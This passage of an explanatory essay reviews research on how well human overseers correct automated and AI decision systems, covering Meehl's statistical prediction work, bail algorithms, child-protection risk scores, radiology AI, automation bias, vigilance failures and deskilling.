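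These conditions help us judge how far to trust a machine, but they also give us reason to doubt people. No living general has practised nuclear war and learned from the results, and Petrov had never seen a real attack on his screen. If a person would decide better in such a case, the reason can't be a better track record.

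## Knowledge that people have and systems lack

Someone with a worse track record than a machine may still have information about a case that the machine lacks. Petrov knew how hastily engineers had put his satellites into service, and a nurse may know that two patients have swapped beds. This is probably the most practical reason for keeping a person involved. Researchers began testing it in the 1920s, when a clerk with a table of figures did the machine's job.

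### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the facts about a person, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts in the same way every time. Both methods can use the same facts, and a formula can even include a psychiatrist's impression of the patient as an input.

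Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin tested how well college counsellors predicted new students' grades. The counsellors had personality tests, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. An equation using only school grades and an aptitude score did about as well for women and better for men.

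Meehl knew that a formula could miss something obvious. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor recently broke a leg and is in a hip cast. Sticking with 84% would be absurd. The equation omits broken legs because they are rare, but many other rare events could also keep a professor at home, and together they might affect a sizable share of people.

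Experts beat formulas less often than we would expect if they were good at spotting such exceptions. Grove and Meehl report a review of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy, in which the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. They counted the two as equal unless the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies in which the expert did better had nothing obvious in common. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 56 years of research, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

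Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to conclude that when experts depart from a formula because of a "broken leg" (a relevant fact the formula lacks), their departures "tend to be incorrect". When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree, and in those exactly one of them is right. An expert who was usually right in those cases would therefore be more accurate overall than the formula, and experts hardly ever are. Where the two were equally accurate, the experts' departures must have been right about half the time. That is better than Grove and Meehl's summary suggests, but the extra information still did not make the experts more accurate than the formula.

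People see too many exceptions like the broken leg, partly because real ones are so convincing. Anyone can see a hip cast and knows that its wearer will probably stay home that evening. A parole board impressed by a prisoner's remorse is on weaker ground, because the remorse may be an act and, even if sincere, may have little to do with reoffending. Memory makes this worse because, as the nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons wrote in a line quoted by Grove and Meehl, "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

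Grove and Meehl also admit a gap in their argument. Experts could be right more often than not when they override a formula because they have noticed something special, a genuine "broken-leg" exception. But they often disagree with a formula only because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and this inconsistency could hide the benefit of the genuine exceptions. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and they advised departing from the formula only in clear-cut cases.

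Some clinicians make a more basic objection, that statistics describe groups while each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl reply that group odds matter even in a single case. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once should still care whether the revolver holds one bullet or five. The two concede that it can be hard to choose the right group. An actuary's estimate of Meehl's own chance of dying within a year would depend on whether the actuary classed him as a man of 75, a man of 75 with a damaged heart valve, or one who also walked five miles a day. Special knowledge about a person puts him in a narrower group, and it improves a prediction only if somebody knows roughly what happens to people in that group.

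### When overrides help

Most of those studies had the expert and the formula work separately. But an overseer sees the system's answers and changes some of them, so the relevant question is how many errors those changes remove and how many they introduce.

Suppose a system that makes yes-or-no decisions is wrong in a share e of cases. The overseer corrects a share h of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. The gain in accuracy is then

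e·h − (1 − e)·f.

The table shows what happens in 10,000 decisions if the overseer corrects half of the errors (h = 50%) and wrongly changes one in fifty correct decisions (f = 2%).

| System's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 180 | +320 | 74% |
| 5% | 250 | 190 | +60 | 57% |
| 1% | 50 | 198 | −148 | 20% |

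With a 5% error rate, the overseer adds 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and with a 1% error rate, the overseer subtracts about 1.5. The break-even point is an error rate of f/(h + f), or about 3.8%. The overseer is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate system leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil. At a 1% error rate, even an overseer who caught every mistake would do more harm than good if they still spoiled 2% of the right answers.

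Habits learned on a poor system can therefore cause harm on a good one. Doctors typically override about half of the warnings from older rule-based software, such as drug-interaction alerts, according to Knowable Magazine. Overriding so many may be sensible if many concern harmless combinations, but it would be a disaster with software that is right 99% of the time.

So far, every error has counted as equally bad. If correcting an error prevents a harm of size A, and spoiling a right answer causes a harm of size B, the gain becomes e·h·A − (1 − e)·f·B. At the 1% error rate, the overseer is worth having once A is about four times B. Suppose the system's errors are all missed blood clots, the overseer's errors are all needless scans, and a missed clot is 50 times as bad as a needless scan. The overseer's 50 corrections then prevent as much harm as 2,500 needless scans would cause, while the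 overseer's errors add only 198 such scans.

An overseer can also do net harm while correcting more answers than they spoil. This could happen if the software never missed a clot but wrongly flagged some healthy patients, and the overseer sometimes dismissed a real clot. At a 5% error rate, the 250 corrections would each prevent a needless scan, but the 190 dismissed clots would do as much harm as 9,500 needless scans. A hospital might reasonably let one doctor add a scan but require two to dismiss a warning.

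### Bail judges

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

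It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed misconduct if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all of the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that none would.

The court's rota provided a way around this. It assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar people, but some released little more than 70% of them and others over 95%. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. By extending the line to a release rate of 100%, they estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each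 risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as a given judge. Matching the release rates is important because a lenient judge may predict misconduct just as well as the algorithm but think that jailing a harmless person is a worse mistake.

At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked people to release at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. (The estimates for single judges are too imprecise to say reliably which ones these were.)

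By the same method, following the algorithm's advice and jailing nearly a fifth of defendants would have reduced misconduct among those released only slightly, from 14.7% to 13.8%. Most judges did worse than the algorithm, even though this left plenty of room for a person with extra information to do better.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They had no more experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offense while on pretrial release,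 they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable drop in misconduct. The earlier case must have been hard to forget, but it had almost no bearing on the next defendant.

Judges may also follow or ignore advice for reasons unrelated to what they know. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that advice can change the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a release that went wrong is easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, with little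 change in misconduct. The judges had more to lose then, which changed their decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

### Child protection staff

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that uses county records to compute a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software estimates a high enough risk that a child will later be removed from home, it labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

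A fault in the software then created an accidental experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 reports from before and after the launch to work out which scores the staff should have seen.

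The workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often, however low the displayed score was. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families in the 11–15 group whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had good reasons for their choices. The workers were worse at noticing inflated scores. They investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had the label by mistake.

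The staff had heard the calls, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to read those records before the county introduced the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can make up for a broken algorithm, but it can't show that they would improve on a working one, because the researchers judged their decisions mainly against the score the software should have produced.

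*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. In this randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, teams of about five social workers chose which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could look up a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both.

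Hospital records were a good measure because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Child protection agencies face a problem similar to the bail judges'. An agency that doesn't visit a family may never learn that a child was hurt, and a visit may prevent the injury that would have justified it. Because the families were assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise have had similar numbers of injuries.

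The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, and that they talked more about what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the workers considered how much good a visit would do. A child can be at high risk in a family that the agency already knows well, where one more visit might change nothing. A score that predicts foster care doesn't measure how much a visit would help.

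The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, since that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that injuries fell, which comes directly from the randomised comparison.

A second randomised trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 reports in Northampton County over 14 months. Access to a score again helped, reducing later reports of maltreatment. But supervisors there arranged more services and foster placements for the children with the highest scores, so the benefit may have come largely from supervisors following the algorithm.

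Nobody has tested why the child protection workers used their discretion better than the bail judges did. The judges usually decided from a short written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas the workers could search the records and, in Grimon and Mills's trial, argue with one another. The bail algorithm also predicted exactly what judges were legally required to consider. The foster care score was a stand-in for what the social workers wanted to know, so they had more to add.

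### Radiologists and blood clots

Radiologists' overrides are much easier to check, because someone else can re-read the scan. In the largest published check, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, reviewed 32,501 chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that software from the company Aidoc agreed with the radiologists on 97.8% of the scans.

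That left 708 disagreements. Expert reviewers sided with the radiologist in 545 of them (77%) and with the software in 163, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covered an early presentation of the results.

The override formula uses only the scans on which the radiologists and the software disagreed, because a scan that both got wrong would have been wrong anyway. Letting the radiologists make the final decision corrected the result on 545 scans and made it wrong on 163, a net gain of 382 scans, or 1.2 percentage points. In this example of useful oversight, the radiologists rarely overrode the software and were usually right when they did.

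In another study, the software made fewer errors than the radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes how researchers ran an AI system on the scans of 3,316 patients after radiologists had already reported on them. Of the 717 patients who had clots, the software missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60. The software raised 2 false alarms and the radiologists raised 9. If a hospital had let those radiologists' reports replace the software's output, errors would have risen from 25 to 69. This overstates the harm, because in real use some of the radiologists would have looked again after seeing the software's warning and found the clot. But the study does show that the result from Northwell won't hold for every hospital and every program.

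The balance can also change as people get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for the same condition. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or slipped into automation bias and stopped checking properly. The rejection rate would fall in both cases, so someone would have to reread the scans to find out which had happened.

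### What language models change

The formulas that Meehl studied, like the scores in the bail and child protection studies, use a fixed list of inputs. If nobody put broken legs on the list, the formula can't account for one. Grove and Meehl pointed out that people can encode anything they can write down, including nurses' notes, but somebody has to decide in advance what to look for.

A language model doesn't need that list. If the professor's file records that he is in a hip cast, the model can infer that he will miss the film, without statistics on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema. It can likewise infer that the raincoat in the bathtub was wet. This removes much of the human advantage in Meehl's example, where the observer's contribution was to understand an unexpected fact that anyone could have written down.

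Much of what the bail judges knew was also in the report in front of them, which described the charges and could mention that a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. The algorithm used none of this information, but a language model could have read the same report. In Allegheny County, a model with access to the records might have detected the mismatch between a score based on no previous history and a thick file.

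People still have an advantage over automated systems when nobody has recorded a relevant fact. An expert nurse described by Patricia Benner saw that a patient's colour had changed before the monitors showed anything, and a social worker who visits a home may see an empty fridge that no caller mentioned. Even a complete set of notes contains only what its writers thought worth recording. People can also find out more by ringing the school or repeating a blood test. Software agents can increasingly do this too, so this advantage will depend on what access hospitals and agencies give them.

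But more information may not lead to better decisions. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed every student and gained nothing by it. Most of the bail judges read a fuller account than the algorithm had and made worse decisions. A language model that reads the whole file could make the same mistake of giving too much weight to a vivid detail, especially since distressing text can shift such models' answers. None of these field studies tested a language model. Researchers could do so, based on Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, by having the model start from the formula's prediction, recording each case in which it departs from that prediction, and counting how often the departures are right.

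If language models turn out to handle the exceptions in the file well, systems that use them will make fewer errors, and the overseer will be in the bottom row of the table, where most overrides by the same person do harm. It would then make sense to override mainly when the overseer is sure of a fact that, like the hip cast, was unavailable to the system and nearly settles the question. A social worker who has just seen a child's burns has such a fact, but one who thought the father sounded evasive on the phone probably doesn't.

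## Why overseers miss errors

A social worker who has information the system lacks can correct its mistake only if she notices the mistake. Overseers often miss mistakes because their attention drifts when errors are rare, they trust the system's answer over their own, or they have lost the skill needed to spot the error. A more accurate system tends to make all three problems worse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

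In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and fly aircraft. Engineers automated what they could of this work because they thought operators were unreliable, then left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching something that rarely changes, and that automation stops them from practising the skills they need to take over. An operator who hasn't been running the plant also needs time to work out what state it is in. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to tell when one of its decisions is wrong. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

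Evidence on how well people keep watch goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about one in six of these double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

The rarity of the target matters as well as the time spent watching. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures, as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group traced most of the difference to how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target, rather than to how well they could tell targets from other objects. People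 who seldom find anything want more evidence, and they give up searching sooner. This is sensible up to a point, because a vague shape in a suitcase probably isn't a gun if guns are very rare, but not when a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm.

A reviewer who sees 100 outputs a day from a system that gets one in 1,000 wrong will meet an error about once every ten working days. If she stops checking for a week, there is a 61% chance that she will miss nothing (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61), and if she does miss an error, she may never hear about it. Almost all of her experience will therefore make checking seem like wasted effort.

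Overseers miss far more errors when they have other duties. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of that system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. People whose only job was to monitor the engines caught nearly all of them. A 2016 review of later research, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), also found that people made more errors when their automated help was consistently accurate than when it was sometimes poor.

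### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was on the loop, sitting behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay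 before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television talent show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. They named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It filmed its drivers but seldom looked at the footage. It had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

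Tempe is an imperfect example of failing vigilance, because the driver chose to stream a television programme, while Mackworth's volunteers were trying their best. Still, the temptation grows with every uneventful hour, and an employer can predict that some drivers will give in. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where a person spots a bad output, from handover, where a person takes control once the system reaches its limits. The car's warning was in effect a handover with a fifth of a second's notice. A one-second delay in braking was tolerable only if the driver was already watching the road, so the safety of Uber's design depended on sustained attention, which people are known to be bad at.

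### Following wrong advice

Even an attentive overseer may rely on a system without adequate checking. This automation bias leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, as when a driver follows a satnav onto a flooded road. It also leads to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied errors of commission in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial pictures one after another, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible,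 but it in fact agreed or disagreed at random.

The robot answered at random. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% before people heard from the robot to 53.8% after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than tossing a coin. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although random agreement was no evidence that they were right.

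The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They rated it as considerably better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them whether any of their answers had been right. Suppose you are right 70% of the time and your partner, judging independently, is right 80% of the time. When you disagree, your partner is right in 63% of cases (0.24 out of 0.38), so giving way is usually the better choice. You would also expect to disagree in four or five rounds out of twelve. The random robot disagreed in about six, which is hardly enough of a difference to reveal that its answers were random. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, and an overseer whose employer has just bought an expensive system will probably assume the same.

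What people know about AI affects how readily they defer to it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20%. It was 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

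The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. In the untimed practice rounds, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, an estimated 8% of cadets changed their answer to match it, compared with 18% of civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, while this made little difference to the civilians.

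Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft (they got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the other group), and people who can do a task need less advice. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, though five practice questions are only a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

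### Doctors and faulty advice

Trained professionals also miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

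| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large falls show how susceptible radiologists can be, but they don't measure how often radiologists err at work. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong, a far higher share than from software in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Some of the deference may also have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed a human expert had written it.

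Language models produce arguments as well as answers, so their mistakes may be more persuasive. Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors.

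After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, the difference averaged about 28 points on the three faulty cases. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse for the doctors than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the doctors still scored lower when the advice contained errors.

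A larger trial in 2026 suggests that doctors can do better if they know which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training saw advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. Some of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. The lights added information from outside the system, so the doctors may have scored higher without being more vigilant.

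### When the system is silent

Errors of omission are harder to study, because the experimenter has to find cases that the system missed and a person might have caught. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 sets of mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software didn't mark. The readers typically found 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it.

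Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the software had missed, the readers made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) than before, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. They were still looking at the pictures almost as actively, so the larger change must have been in how they interpreted what they saw, or in exactly where they looked.

Unexpectedly, the software's false alarms made the readers less likely to raise false alarms themselves. When the software had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the software and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had three false marks. Six of the ten readers thought she needed further tests when they worked without the software, but only two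 did when they could see the marks.

Readers using the software recalled fewer women in both kinds of case. Part of the effect may therefore have been a generally higher threshold for recall, perhaps because readers relied on the software to find most of the cancers and dismissed marks it scored as only mildly suspicious. Everyone read the images without the software first, and no group read them twice without it, so the study can't rule out that readers would have recalled fewer women the second time anyway.

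Software can still improve detection overall despite a loss of this size on the cancers it misses. Suppose it misses 15% of cancers and readers become 32 points worse at finding those. That lowers overall detection by 4.8 points (0.15 × 32). To break even, the software has to improve detection of the other 85% by about 5.6 points, which it may well do. Sánchez reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists, or to screening supported by AI. The AI-supported programme detected 80.5% of cancers and the ordinary one 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. The AI-supported programme may have achieved this even though its radiologists overlooked the software's misses as often as the English readers did.

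### Losing the skill

The English readers could find most of those cancers when they worked alone, but an overseer who has relied on a system for years may no longer be able to do the task unaided. This was an early worry about airline pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out which instrument had failed, the kind of thinking an overseer most needs.

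In medicine, the study that drew most attention came from Poland in 2025. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software marks likely adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen. The study counted only colonoscopies done without the software. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

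If the software caused that fall, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less careful when they knew the software wasn't there to help, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

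Sánchez wrote in October 2026 that this was the only direct evidence on loss of skill that the review's search had identified, but a Norwegian trial had appeared in June. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

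| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped that the doctors would learn from it and keep the improvement. But once they adjusted for differences between patients, neither group differed significantly from where it had started after losing access to the software.

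This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are statistically compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a slight gain. A fall from 28% to between 23% and 26% would fit both studies if the two measures are comparable, but they may not be. An earlier trial found that such software helps mainly with growths under 10 mm, many of them 5 mm or smaller, so doctors could have become worse at spotting the smallest growths without affecting the Norwegian measure. Also, three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

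Neither study can show what happens to people who learn the job with the software from the beginning. Bainbridge noticed that the first generation of supervisors in automated plants had all been manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't be. The hotline workers in Allegheny County who spotted faulty risk scores had likewise learned to read the records before the scores existed.

### Rejecting good advice

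Overseers can also trust a system too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast how well business students would do, and to bet on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were much less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecasters. People seem to lose confidence in a machine more readily than in a person who makes the same mistake.

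The most notorious military case is the *Vincennes*. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode this with their own wrong judgement. The system's data also showed the aircraft climbing, while some of the crew reported it diving towards them.

Recent evidence from breast screening shows that overseers can make the same error without being under stress. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from 50,000 women in England and replaced one of the two usual human readers with AI. When the AI and the remaining reader disagreed, other readers arbitrated. They correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled its alarms for some women whose cancer was found later, between screenings or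 at the next one.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read mammograms after a first reader, which was sometimes an AI. They missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly marked. The radiologists knew that the first reader was an AI in seven of those 13 cases, but not in the other six. There is no sign in this small sample that they dismissed the marks because a machine had made them. Most of the lesions were small or subtle, and the radiologists probably didn't find the marks convincing.

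Doctors may also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, by now an old model. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that didn't fit their first impression.

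Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, so the cadets' training hadn't helped with this error. These figures are questionable. The experiment had 702 civilians with five easy rounds each, and the AI gave advice in about four ninths of those rounds. That makes about 1,560 trials, but the count covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so someone who was right from the start and stayed right would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

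Outside the laboratory, seeing a system make mistakes doesn't always make people less willing to rely on it. By the second year, the American radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots had seen it make many errors, yet they rejected far fewer of its findings than at first.

### Whether high stakes protect against these errors

Holbrook and colleagues tried to make their participants more careful by reminding them that errors could kill children. Participants still deferred to a robot whose advice was random in most of the cases where it disagreed with them. The stakes did make them more reluctant to fire, since they were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy.

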